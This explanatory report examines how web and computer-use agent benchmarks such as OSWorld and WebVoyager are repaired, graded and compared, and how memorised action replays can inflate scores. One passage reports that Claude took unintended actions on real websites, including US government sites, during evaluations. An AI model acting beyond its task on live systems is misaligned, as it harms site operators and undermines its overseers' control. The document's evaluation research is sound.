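### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

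Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 update, when the best systems scored almost 70%. The published percentages are based on how often its two reviewers agreed about a task, so they are more than one person's impression, but they still involve judgment, especially about which instructions are too ambiguous.

The review estimates that about 10% of tasks rely on live data, about 10% have serious errors and about 10% have had their instructions changed since July. These groups can overlap, so the estimates can't be added to conclude that 30% of the benchmark is affected. A task that relies on live data could break when the data changes, but it may still work now. Many serious errors have nothing to do with websites. For example, one task asks for code that calculates a price from a table, and its stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. An error like this stays the same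 until someone corrects it. Some web tasks also have errors that weren't caused by changes to a website. In one task, the instruction gives only the dates for a car rental at Boston's airport, but the grader also requires pick-up and return at noon.

Dong and colleagues found further evidence that faults remained after the update. They examined 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures and judged ten of those verdicts wrong. In eight runs the agent had found a valid solution that the grader rejected, and in two the task was broken. One task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the disagreements and a sample of the rest.

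The ten wrong verdicts make up 17.5% of the 57 failures, not of all tasks. If an agent fails 40% of a benchmark and 17.5% of those verdicts are wrong, its score is 7 percentage points too low. The real error could be larger or smaller, since the sample was small and the team did not look for failures wrongly marked as successes.

Such errors matter more as scores approach 100%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August 2026, lists a top score of 90.2% and a score of 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 361 tasks, the top score means about 35 failures, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the number of tasks with serious errors. The failed tasks aren't necessarily the faulty ones, because some faults make a task too easy and later repairs may have removed others. But the two systems differ by only about 15 tasks, so a modest number of faulty tasks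 could account for the gap.

### Does repair break comparisons?

Epoch AI is wary of OSWorld's continual changes because repairs to the benchmark can be mistaken for progress by agents. It calls the changes "a highly atypical practice for non-live benchmarks". The alternative is to leave the faults in place so that every score stays comparable.

Comparing agents on a faulty task works if the fault never changes, as with a wrong stored answer, because every agent faces the same fault. Once the fault is repaired, new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the evaluator tests the earlier agents again.

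A website redesign can break a benchmark's graders. Suppose an agent completes ten OSWorld web tasks in 2024, and a redesign then breaks the graders for all ten. If the evaluator tests the identical agent again in 2025, its score on 361 tasks falls by 2.8 percentage points, although nobody has edited the benchmark. The 2024 and 2025 scores are therefore not comparable. Repairing the graders would make them comparable again, provided that the redesign did not also change how hard the tasks are.

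Users also make their own corrections when the maintainers do nothing. XLANG Lab says that most users who found a fault had little reason to report it. Groups developed their own versions of the environment, and some modified tasks to get higher scores. Without official repairs, a benchmark could therefore split into many versions under the same name.

Terminal-Bench provides the clearest measurement of the effect of repairing tasks. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Twelve of the 28 had broken because software packages, online services or web content had changed. The team then ran 19 agents on both versions.

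The agents' ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. But individual scores changed by as much as 12 percentage points. The two weakest agents scored slightly worse on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain from them.

An evaluator might hope to convert old scores with a formula. The line that best fits the 19 agents is:

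new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

The formula predicts that an agent scoring 60% on version 2.0 would score about 64.5% on version 2.1. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored over 7 points more than predicted. Chance may explain part of the gap, since scores also vary between runs of the same version. Even so, the formula is too rough to settle a close comparison, and the only safe method is to run the older agent again on version 2.1.

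Five tasks whose graders had rejected valid solutions produced about 63% of the total change on repaired tasks. Agents had succeeded on each at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than 50% of the time afterwards. None of the five was among the 12 drift cases, so most of the change did not come from drift. Among those 12, the success rate rose for five tasks, fell for six and stayed the same for one, and the average rose by less than 3 points. In several, outside changes had broken the reference solution, but agents could still succeed. Terminal-Bench relies more on software packages than on commercial websites, so drift may have a larger effect on a web benchmark.

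### Deleting or replacing expired tasks

Maintainers can also delete a task instead of repairing it. This takes little work, but some kinds of tasks expire more often than others. A task about booking travel is more likely to disappear than one about looking up an old encyclopedia article. After several rounds of deletion, the benchmark contains a larger share of tasks on stable websites, and a higher score may partly reflect that change.

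Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. Tasks of up to five steps are easy, those of six to ten are medium, and longer ones are hard. This keeps the overall mix stable but matches tasks only roughly. The team points out that the same goal can be much harder on one website than on another. Two seven-step tasks both count as medium even if agents usually pass one and fail the other.

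### XLANG Lab's answer and what it leaves open

XLANG Lab tried to keep scores comparable by preferring to change graders rather than tasks. If the instruction and the starting state stay the same, the agent still faces the same problem. An evaluator who had saved the machine's final state could apply the new grader to an old run. That would not work if the instruction had changed, because the agent had responded to a different request.

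XLANG Lab says it changed instructions only when absolutely necessary, but Epoch AI found that the July update affected most instructions. Both statements could be true if many instructions needed small clarifications, though even these can make a task easier. XLANG Lab added details that agents previously had to guess, such as the required file format or a restriction to a program's built-in features.

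Buchanan and colleagues object to an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench by the Chinese AI company Z.ai. When an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to match the test. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because an instruction that describes the test gives away part of the answer. They sometimes changed the instruction too, as in one database task, where they added a hidden requirement to leave the original file unchanged.

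XLANG Lab also runs agents centrally. Developers who want a verified result give the lab their agent's code, and the lab runs it on its own cloud machines. They must let the lab publish the code but need not release the underlying model. The lab lists these results separately from self-reported scores, and asks users of the updated benchmark to compare their results with the new ones.

Central runs remove many differences between machines and prevent private changes to the tasks, but they don't make every row of the table comparable. The team tests agents as developers submit them, so a website may change between one test and the next. Institutions the team trusts may send records of their own runs instead. If a company has withdrawn an old model, nobody can test it on the repaired tasks.

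XLANG Lab made the 2025 update in place, so the new tasks appeared at the same address as the old ones, and further changes followed. A score reported on "OSWorld-Verified" may therefore come from the July 2025 files or a later set. Buchanan and colleagues recommend giving each release a number, a public list of changes and a digital fingerprint for every task. Readers could then check whether two agents received exactly the same instructions and graders.

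However, OSWorld's maintainers cannot require a particular version of a live website such as TripAdvisor, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers can for a software package. XLANG Lab says that if it started again, it would monitor tasks continuously and build more simulated websites. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper describes 31 websites that the evaluator hosts, partly so that page layouts don't change.

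## WebVoyager: one benchmark run as many different tests

WebVoyager introduced 643 tasks on 15 live websites in 2024, along with an agent that completed 57% of them. In October 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard scored 99.19%. The two percentages don't measure progress on a single test, because the agents' developers chose different tasks, dates and graders, although agents have certainly improved in between.

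In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark. Two annotators independently reviewed all 643 tasks, and the team compared the published results of nine agents. They describe 11 shortcomings: five in the tasks themselves, such as ambiguous wording, and six in how developers run and grade the tasks and report the results.

All five authors list Emergence AI, a company that builds web agents, as an affiliation. Three of them also wrote the paper on the company's agent, Agent-E, whose score the company promoted in a blog post, *Our Agent-E SOTA Results on the WebVoyager Benchmark*. Several competitors have since reported higher scores, so the company benefits if readers doubt those scores. However, readers can check much of the audit against the developers' documents, which mostly support it.

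### Nine agents compared

The table condenses the team's comparison.

| Agent | Tasks | Grading | Run from | CAPTCHAs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | 643 | People and a model | Not stated | Not stated | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | Model, using 1 screenshot | Not stated | Count as failures | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | People | India | Count as failures | 73% |
| Runner H | Not stated | Model, using 5 screenshots | United States | Not stated | 67% |
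| Browser Use | 588 | Model; people recheck failures | Not stated | Not stated | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Model | Not stated | Not stated | 86% |
| Convergence | 640 | Model, using 15 screenshots; people check every run | Not stated | Not stated | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Some removed, number not stated | Three people per task | Not stated | Not stated | 83.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | 608 | Model | Not stated | Not stated | 87% |

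OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) describes Operator's tasks and grading, which Akkil and colleagues list as unknown. OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, allowed one attempt at each of the others and had GPT-4o grade the results. It also warned that scores may not be directly comparable when they come from different times and exclude different tasks.

### Dates and opening hours

More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Evaluators have to change these dates once they have passed, and each team has done so differently:

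- The team behind *Agent-E* (2024) added eight months, which turned the Bali trip into an August one.
- Browser Use added a year, according to Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*.
- Microsoft's researchers, in *Fara-7B* (2025), moved the Bali trip to January 2026.
- Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, added three years to the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks.

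These choices affect how hard a task is. Many booking websites show one or two months at a time, so an agent may need two clicks to reach a date two months away but ten to reach one ten months away. Prices and availability also vary with the season. Changing the year can move a date to a different weekday. One task asks for a hotel in Paris for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024". March 3 was a Sunday that year, so the dates already didn't quite match a weekend, and adding a year makes March 3 a Monday.

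Akkil and colleagues replaced fixed dates with dates calculated from the day of the test. In their version of the Bali task, a script sets arrival 20 days after the test and departure 24 days after it. An agent tested in May and another tested in November therefore search equally far ahead. The seasons still differ, so the November agent may find fewer rooms or higher prices.

Some tasks also depend on the time of day. One asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not open 24 hours. Agent-E's evaluators worked during Indian office hours, when it is night in Texas and most locksmiths that aren't open 24 hours are closed. The revised task asks for locksmiths open at 10 a.m., so the answer no longer depends on the time of day.

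### Which websites the agent can use

Each task starts on a particular website, but the original instructions don't require the agent to stay there, so it can try Google if the site's own search is awkward. Xue and colleagues built a very simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer, without using any other features of the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. An evaluator who forbids outside searches is therefore giving a harder test than one who allows them.

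Location and bot detection also affect what an agent can reach, yet only two of the nine agents' developers disclosed a country. Cambridge Dictionary accounts for 43 tasks, or 6.7% of the benchmark. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested two versions of their agent, 93% of runs on this site ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site. They removed all 43 tasks. Browser Use reported a 91% success rate on the same site. Being blocked on every one of these tasks, rather than succeeding on 91% of them, would lower an agent's score on the full benchmark by about 6 percentage points.

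Other teams try to avoid blocks. *Surfer 2* (2025), whose agent is listed at 97.1% on Steel.dev's leaderboard, switched between proxies and used Bing for tasks that depended on Google. This kept the tests running, but searching Bing is not quite the same task as searching Google.

Testers also have to decide when to retry a run. Microsoft's team restarted a run up to five times if the connection dropped or a page failed to load, but never because the agent had given a wrong answer. While developing the system that collected Fara-7B's training data, the team found that such retries raised the system's success rate on WebVoyager from 49% to 53%. Moving the browsers to a commercial hosting service added another 2 percentage points. Changes this small could partly reflect chance.

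### What removing tasks does to a score

Developers disagree about which tasks have become impossible. Around the start of 2025, Convergence removed 3 tasks, Skyvern 8, OpenAI 35 and Browser Use 55. The websites probably did not change enough in a few weeks to explain the range. Akkil and colleagues judged many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed to be difficult rather than impossible.

Developers can also rewrite a task. Zunic gives chocolate chip cookie recipes as an example of something the agent could not find. Skyvern kept a task of this kind but lowered the required rating from five stars to at least 4.5, which many more recipes meet. Skyvern calls its changes minor and published a full list of them.

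Excluding 55 tasks could by itself have raised Browser Use's score by as much as 7.6 points or lowered it by about one. The company reported 89.1%, or about 524 successes on 588 tasks. (Zunic's post gives the number of tasks as 586, although 643 minus 55 is 588.) If the agent would have failed all 55 removed tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 524/643, or 81.5%. If it would have passed them all, its full score would be 90.0%.

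In general, removing tasks changes a score by:

share of tasks removed × (success rate on kept tasks − success rate on removed tasks)

Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed 107 tasks, of which 48 were on an earlier team's list of impossible tasks, 43 were the Cambridge Dictionary tasks and 16 had outdated wording. They measured the effect directly by also running one version of their agent on the full benchmark. It scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536, a difference of 8.9 points. The automatic grader passed the agent on 17 of the removed tasks, so counting all 107 as failures would have been too harsh.

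On Online-Mind2Web, the same agent gained only 0.4 points when the team removed 20 of the 300 tasks because the websites had blocked it. The agent scored about 26% on the benchmark and had passed around 4 of the 20 removed tasks, close to its average. Removing blocked tasks changes the score most when an agent does well on the remaining tasks.

For this reason, even a shared list of exclusions can widen the gap between two agents. Suppose no agent can complete any of the 55 tasks that Browser Use removed. Leaving them out adds 7.6 points for an agent that scores 89.1% on the remaining tasks, but 4.3 points for one that scores 50%.

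### Graders that recheck only failures

Browser Use's automatic grader could label a run a success, a failure or unknown. Zunic says the original grader was unreliable, so people reviewed the runs labelled "unknown" or "failed" and corrected mistakes. They did not review the runs labelled successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 480 of 600 runs, or 80%, and an automatic grader misjudges 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It rejects 48 successful runs and accepts 12 failed ones, so the agent scores 74%. If people recheck only the rejected runs, they restore the 48 but miss the 12, and the score rises to 82%. This is closer to the true rate, but all the remaining errors favour the agent. An equally good competitor whose developers didn't recheck any runs would score 8 points lower.

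Automatic graders can also score agents too highly overall. Fara-7B scored 73.5% when GPT-4o graded its runs using WebVoyager's official instructions. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, then ran the model again on the same revised tasks, and human graders gave it 62%. Because these were new runs, chance may explain part of the difference, but the *Fara-7B* paper reports that human graders also gave the other models lower scores.

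The developers of Surfer 2 asked GPT-4o for three verdicts on each run and took the majority. This reduces noise but not bias.

Human graders also disagree, especially when a task is vague. Some WebVoyager tasks ask the agent to "book" a hotel when it is only meant to find one, and others ask for a "high-rated" recipe without giving a minimum rating. If a task asks the agent to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, one grader might accept a page of search results while another might expect the agent to name a paper.

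### The revised benchmark and Operator's 68.6%

Akkil and colleagues revised the benchmark to remove many of these choices. Their version has 535 tasks, with 45 in the search engine category and 35 for each of the other 14 websites. Each instruction names the website the agent must use, and finishing the task elsewhere counts as a failure. The team recommends connecting from a US IP address. A person may solve a CAPTCHA if it appears on a website the task requires. Evaluators may repeat a run if something outside the agent, such as an outage, clearly caused the failure, but not if the agent made a mistake or its software crashed.

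People grade every run using written criteria for each task. Two annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. On 535 tasks, that leaves about 22 disagreements, and how they are resolved could change a score by about 4 points at most.

The team then tested OpenAI's Operator and measured a success rate of 68.6%, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (January 2025) had reported 87% on the original benchmark and described most of its tasks as relatively simple.

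The environment alone cannot explain the 18.4-point gap, because the tasks changed too. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original tasks were too easy, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model may simply remember. They replaced these with harder ones. Removing the easy tasks explains little of the gap, since an agent that passed all of them and scored 87% overall would still score about 85% on the rest, but the harder replacements could explain more. The team also required specific websites and used human graders instead of GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later switched Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3, so the two scores may come from different models.

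Two other evaluations of OpenAI's technology help narrow down the causes. Microsoft's team tested the version that OpenAI offers to developers, and Browserbase tested OpenAI's agent alongside Google's and Anthropic's. VentureBeat reported Browserbase's result.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | 608 | GPT-4o | 87% |
| *Fara-7B*, October and November 2025 | About 595, some 50 of them with new dates | GPT-4o | 70.9% |
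| Akkil and colleagues | 535, revised | People | 68.6% |
| Browserbase, published October 2025 | Same list for all three companies' agents | People | 61.0% |

The *Fara-7B* result is the most useful comparison with OpenAI's own. Both teams used WebVoyager's automatic grading method with GPT-4o, and Microsoft removed more impossible tasks than OpenAI did, which should have helped the agent. The agent still scored 16 points lower than OpenAI reported. A gap almost as large as the one Akkil and colleagues found can therefore occur without stricter graders or harder tasks.

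This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nine or ten months of website changes either, because Microsoft also used different browser software. OpenAI had tested the agent in Operator's own browser because the model relies on seeing the address bar and the back button. Microsoft also stopped each run after 100 steps, whereas OpenAI's default limit was 200. The agent averaged 38 steps in Microsoft's tests, so the lower limit probably affected only a minority of runs.

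### What a report on a live benchmark should state

Akkil and colleagues ask developers to publish completion times and either videos or step-by-step screenshots along with the success rate. The developers of *CAP* (2026), another benchmark on live websites, recommend giving the date of the evaluation. They also publish the time at which annotators prepared each task, and try to test agents within about a week of it. The WebVoyager results suggest a longer list. To interpret a score, readers need to know:

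- **When and where the runs took place.** This includes the dates, the country the agent connected from and any proxies. If tasks depend on opening hours, it also includes the time of day.
- **The exact tasks.** The developer should publish the final wording, the rule for updating dates, and a reason for each task removed or rewritten. A second score that counts removed tasks as failures shows how much the exclusions could matter.
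- **What the agent was allowed to do.** The main points are whether it could leave the starting website, how many steps it had, and which model and browser software it used.
- **How the evaluator handled CAPTCHAs, outages and retries.** The number of affected runs matters as much as the rule.
- **How grading worked.** The report should name the model or describe the human graders, and say which verdicts people rechecked.
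- **The verdict on every task.** An overall percentage doesn't show which tasks the agent passed.

The last item lets readers repair some comparisons later. If two developers publish every verdict, readers can recalculate both scores on the tasks their evaluations share. Akkil and colleagues propose that maintainers formally remove tasks that become impossible and update all earlier scores, which also requires the individual verdicts. Some companies already publish them. Skyvern released its entire WebVoyager run, and Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* announced the release of 3,772 human-checked runs, including the failures.

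Recalculating scores cannot correct for websites that changed between two tests, so the agents have to be run side by side. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes self-reported WebVoyager scores as difficult to compare and points to Browserbase's tests, in which every agent attempted the same tasks on the same websites on the same day. Google's model scored 79.9%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 69.4% and OpenAI's agent 61.0%. Browserbase was working with Google DeepMind at the time, so it had an interest in the results, but it gave all three agents the same limits and had people grade their runs.

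## Self-hosted copies of websites and apps, and what they cost

Browserbase compared three companies' agents fairly by testing them on the same live websites on the same day. To add an agent released a month later, it would have to retest all the older ones too. If the evaluator runs a copy of each website instead, the new agent can start from the same pages and data as the older ones. *WebArena* (2023) uses copies for this reason, and names CAPTCHAs, unpredictable content changes and configuration changes as obstacles to fair comparison over time.

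Agents can also do harm on live websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Self-hosted copies leave out much of the real web. If they always start in the same state, an agent can also pass by repeating a memorised solution.

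### How a self-hosted environment works

The evaluator first packages the software in a virtual machine or in containers. Containers share the operating system of the machine they run on, so they start faster and take up less space than virtual machines. WebArena's copies run on open-source software that many real websites also use, and they contain data from those websites.

This data is a snapshot, so the grader can rely on a stored answer. If a jacket is the cheapest in the copied shop today, it will still be the cheapest next year.

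The evaluator also has to control the clock. Otherwise a copied booking site would reject a date in January 2024 once that date had passed, as a live site does. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in 20 Android apps, resets the simulated phone's clock along with its data.

Cutting off the outside network keeps software updates, adverts and live search results out of the test. Designers often leave the connection open, as in OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.

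Before each task, the evaluator restores the starting state to remove the previous agent's purchases and messages. For a virtual machine, this usually means loading a saved snapshot. Smaller environments can reload their files. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts every run of its six small apps from a saved copy of all the data and appearance settings.

If a self-hosted copy works as intended, the same actions always lead to the same result, but the agent may still choose different actions each time. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents ten purpose-built websites and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed seed, a number that makes the program generate the same data in every run. Randomness in the language model and changes in the service that provides it can still alter the outcome.

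### REAL's hosted replicas

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, provides replicas of 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Gmail and LinkedIn. Prices, availability, dates and time zones never change. The agent starts logged in and meets no CAPTCHAs. The browser stores everything the agent does on a site, and visiting an address ending in "/clear" erases that record. For tasks that change something, such as booking a flat, the grader compares the stored data before and after the run. A language model grades tasks that ask for information.

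REAL's developers host its replicas on Vercel, a commercial service, and agents reach them over the open internet (Kara et al.), so the benchmark is not strictly self-hosted. Evaluators don't have to install anything, but they depend on the host being reachable and on the developers leaving the sites unchanged.

The tasks have also changed. AGI Inc., the company behind REAL, now supplies two sets of tasks, and its software uses the older set by default. The best model in Garg and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of 112 tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75%, but that page covers 233 tasks, so some of the rise may come from the different selection of tasks.

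Scores can differ even on the original 112 tasks. GPT-4o completed 16 of them in tests by Garg and colleagues and 19 in tests by Kara and colleagues, who ran REAL's demonstration agent without added failures. Chance, different settings or a change to the hosted sites could explain the gap.

### OSWorld 2.0's 31 websites

XLANG Lab built its own websites for OSWorld 2.0 after having trouble with live ones. They include stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank, and each runs in a container. Before a task, a setup script loads the site's starting state, such as the messages in an inbox, from a structured text file. A cookie identifies each agent, so several agents can use the same site at once without seeing one another's changes. After the task, the grader reads the site's final state and any files the agent uploaded.

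Most of the sites have invented names. The Gmail replica, for instance, is called MailHub, partly because agents keep full access to the open web and could go to the real Gmail by mistake after closing a tab. In the lab's own tests, all web traffic went through a residential proxy, which makes the agent appear to connect from a private home, though local copies would not need this.

A self-hosted site can still change during a run if its designers plan it that way. In ten OSWorld 2.0 tasks, emails or chat messages with new requirements arrive while the agent is working. In one, the agent fills in a purchase order, and its manager then raises the budget and changes the approved supplier. Because the change is planned, every agent that attempts the task faces it.

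To keep scores comparable, XLANG Lab gives each release a fixed set of tasks, website code and machine images. Corrections go into a new release, and the old one stays unchanged. This solves much of the version problem that followed the 2025 repairs of the original OSWorld.

Evaluations on the same release can still use different models to grade the agent and simulate the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the official June 2026 release, but with Qwen3.7-Plus as both the grader for open-ended judgments and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. The lab checked four models as graders, not including Qwen3.7-Plus, and found that they agreed with people on 93% to 98.5% of judgments.

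Model judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. If two graders disagreed on 5% of those judgments, weighted by their value, the average partial score would differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points. The share of fully completed tasks is more sensitive to such disagreements, because one rejected checkpoint can make a complete task incomplete.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and 83.5% of those in OSWorld-Verified. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for OSWorld-Verified, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of self-hosting.

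### WebDS's live and containerised tracks

To measure the effect of copying a website, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the same tasks on both the live site and the copy. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025) could be used for such a test. It has 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites, with one track on live sites and another on containerised copies of some of them. A gap in scores between the tracks soon after copying would show the effect of the copying, and any growth in that gap over the following year would show the effect of later changes to the live sites.

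The main results cover only the live track, so they don't compare performance on the live sites with performance on the copies. The best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5.1, completed 22.2% of the tasks. People completed about 90%, also on the live sites, which the team says were identical to the copies at the time.

The live track probably uses some copied sites too. Hsu and colleagues note that their Reddit and shopping sites are the same as WebArena's, which are copies. Some tasks also ask the agent to post on Reddit or delete a customer's review, which an evaluator could hardly allow on the real websites.

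### Cached and simulated tools

Agents that call online services directly face the same instability. Most benchmarks of tool use therefore simulate the services, according to *LiveMCPBench*. ToolBench, an early exception, used real services, but many of its tools stopped working when those services changed their interfaces.

*StableToolBench* (2024) put a virtual server between the agent and ToolBench's services. When the agent makes a request, the server first looks for a stored response to an identical request. If it finds none, it calls the real service, and if that doesn't answer, a simulator produces a response. The server stores the new response, whether real or simulated, for the next agent that makes the same request.

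A simulated response can thus become permanent. Suppose a currency service has shut down and the simulator supplies a plausible but wrong exchange rate. Every later agent that makes the same request gets that rate, so the test is repeatable. But if the grader checks for the true rate, every agent that relies on the service fails. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) draws the same distinction between consistency and correctness, noting that an environment can return the same wrong answer every time.

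Where DynamicMCPBench's recordings would return an error for an unfamiliar request, StableToolBench lets the agent continue, though possibly with false information.

One way to reduce such errors is to train the simulator on real responses. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) presents a model that imitates more than 7,000 real services. The paper also describes a version trained on about 110,500 examples from StableToolBench's accumulated data, and compares the simulated services with the real ones. *ParaTool* (2026) still uses the original benchmark as one of its tests.

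### Why each task needs its own check

XLANG Lab and Epoch AI have shown that some OSWorld tasks depend on live websites. However, D'Oro and colleagues rate the benchmark as fully sandboxed, meaning that it has no outside dependencies and resets reliably.

MobileWorld and REAL receive the same rating, although some MobileWorld tasks also need the internet and REAL's sites run on someone else's servers. The scale's middle grade, for environments with some outside dependencies, would suit all three benchmarks better.

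A benchmark can also be wrongly labelled as changing between runs. Ding and Wang describe several benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, as partly random because web pages change between runs. This is true of some OSWorld tasks but not of WebArena, whose pages are copies that change only when an agent or the evaluator changes them.

The label "sandboxed" doesn't fit every task in a benchmark that mixes sandboxed and live tasks. If 10% of the 361 OSWorld tasks that don't use Google Drive rely on live data, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the label is wrong for about 36 of them and roughly right for the rest. An evaluator who knows which tasks rely on live data can report a separate score for each group. A fall in only the live group's score would suggest that websites had changed.

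The check has to cover setup and grading as well as the agent's own work, because some OSWorld tasks use the internet only to download a starting file or to fetch a current value for the grader.

An evaluator can find many of these dependencies by blocking the network and running each task's reference solution. If the solution fails, the task probably needs something from outside, and a log of the addresses the machine tries to contact shows what it needs. These checks can miss dependencies, because an agent may open a website that the reference solution never used.

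### Realism and coverage

Someone has to build and maintain every copy, so benchmarks include few websites. REAL has 11 and OSWorld 2.0 has 31. Detailed copies can also take a lot of computing resources to run. According to Ullrich and colleagues, a full website clone of the kind WebArena uses can need over 100 gigabytes. Their own simple apps need less than 10 megabytes of memory but have far fewer functions than a commercial website.

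Designers also remove some of the things that make real websites difficult. An agent tested on REAL never has to log in or deal with a CAPTCHA, and REAL's shop never changes its layout. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle those problems on Amazon. Garg and colleagues also used AI-generated data for some of their sites.

Copies are better for testing rare situations. An evaluator cannot make Amazon sell out of a product or reject a payment at a chosen moment. REAL lets evaluators add delays and errors by changing the web address that starts a task.

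How much the missing realism matters depends on the task. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's copies for its laborious web tasks because many of them involve collecting large amounts of information. If the agent has to count a shop's reviews, one new review on a live site would change the right answer. The paper still describes real websites as necessary for testing general navigation. For tasks that would work on both, a matched run of WebDS's two tracks would show whether agents that do well on copies also do well on live sites.

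### A script that never looks at the screen

D'Oro and colleagues tested how well an agent could score by memorising solutions. They ran a leading AI model on each benchmark and saved the clicks and keystrokes from a successful attempt at each task. A script of about one megabyte then repeated these actions in order. It contained no AI model and received no screenshots.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Script's success rate |
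|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld, the script and Claude differed by half a percentage point, or about two tasks. On MobileWorld, the script completed about eight more tasks than Gemini. On DigiWorld, where the starting state varies between runs, the script failed almost every task.

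A script can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success per task. Suppose the model completes a task with probability p and makes k independent attempts. It fails every time with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attempt succeeds, the script stores the actions. They will work again if the task always starts in the same state and responds in the same way. The formula therefore gives the script's expected success rate on the task, and the average over all tasks gives its expected score on the benchmark. This quantity is also known as pass@k, a measure from code generation that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

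For a task with p = 0.3, the script's expected success rate is 30% after one recorded attempt, 66% after three and 97% after ten. With enough recorded attempts, a script could complete every task that the model has any chance of completing, but no unsolvable ones.

The gain depends on how the model's successes are spread across tasks. If the model has a 50% chance of completing each task, five attempts per task would give the script an expected score of 97%. If the model always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, the script scores 50% however many attempts it draws on. This may be why the script gained so much more on MobileWorld than on OSWorld. A difference in the number of recorded attempts, k, could also explain it, but D'Oro and colleagues do not give k for either benchmark.

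### When the formula fails

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The task starts in exactly the same state each time.
- The same actions have the same effects, including at the same speed.
- The grader gives the same verdict on the same result.
- The recorded attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

A task on a live website can break the first two, because the page may have changed since the recording. Self-hosted tasks can break them too. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to close an advert that appears at a random position and keeps moving, so a recorded click would probably miss it. A click can also miss on a slow computer if the script clicks before a button has appeared. A language model used as a grader may accept a result in one run and reject it in another.

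If a stored success works again only with probability r, the script's expected success rate falls to r × [1 − (1 − p)^k]. For example, if the model completes a task 70% of the time, the script will almost certainly have a success to copy after three attempts. But if that copy works only 70% of the time, the script's expected success rate is 68%, slightly below the model's 70%.

A failed replay can be useful to evaluators because it can reveal a task that has stopped working. Pan and colleagues replayed recorded steps on live websites to find such tasks.

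### What the replay result means for other scores

The experiment shows only that a score on a fixed benchmark isn't enough to tell whether an agent solved the tasks or memorised their solutions. D'Oro and colleagues conclude more broadly that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions, not whether it can reason about what it sees. But Claude had to work out the actions before the script could copy them, so Claude's 70.6% still reflects real ability.

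A model could memorise solutions by accident if recorded solutions enter its training data. XLANG Lab publishes its agents' runs along with OSWorld 2.0's tasks, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* announces plans to release a reference solution for each of its 1,800 tasks. Publishing these materials helps other researchers find faulty tasks, but it also gives future models more to memorise. The replay experiment did not test whether any current model has memorised solutions.

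Keeping some tasks private makes memorisation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking those tasks for faults. Hsu and colleagues publish 470 of WebDS's tasks and hold back the other 400 for official scores, using a different selection from time to time.

### Varying the environment on purpose

As another precaution, evaluators can change the environment between runs and record each change. A click replayed from an earlier run then often lands in the wrong place. Because the changes are recorded, evaluators can repeat any run exactly and give two agents the same versions, which they can't do with a live website.

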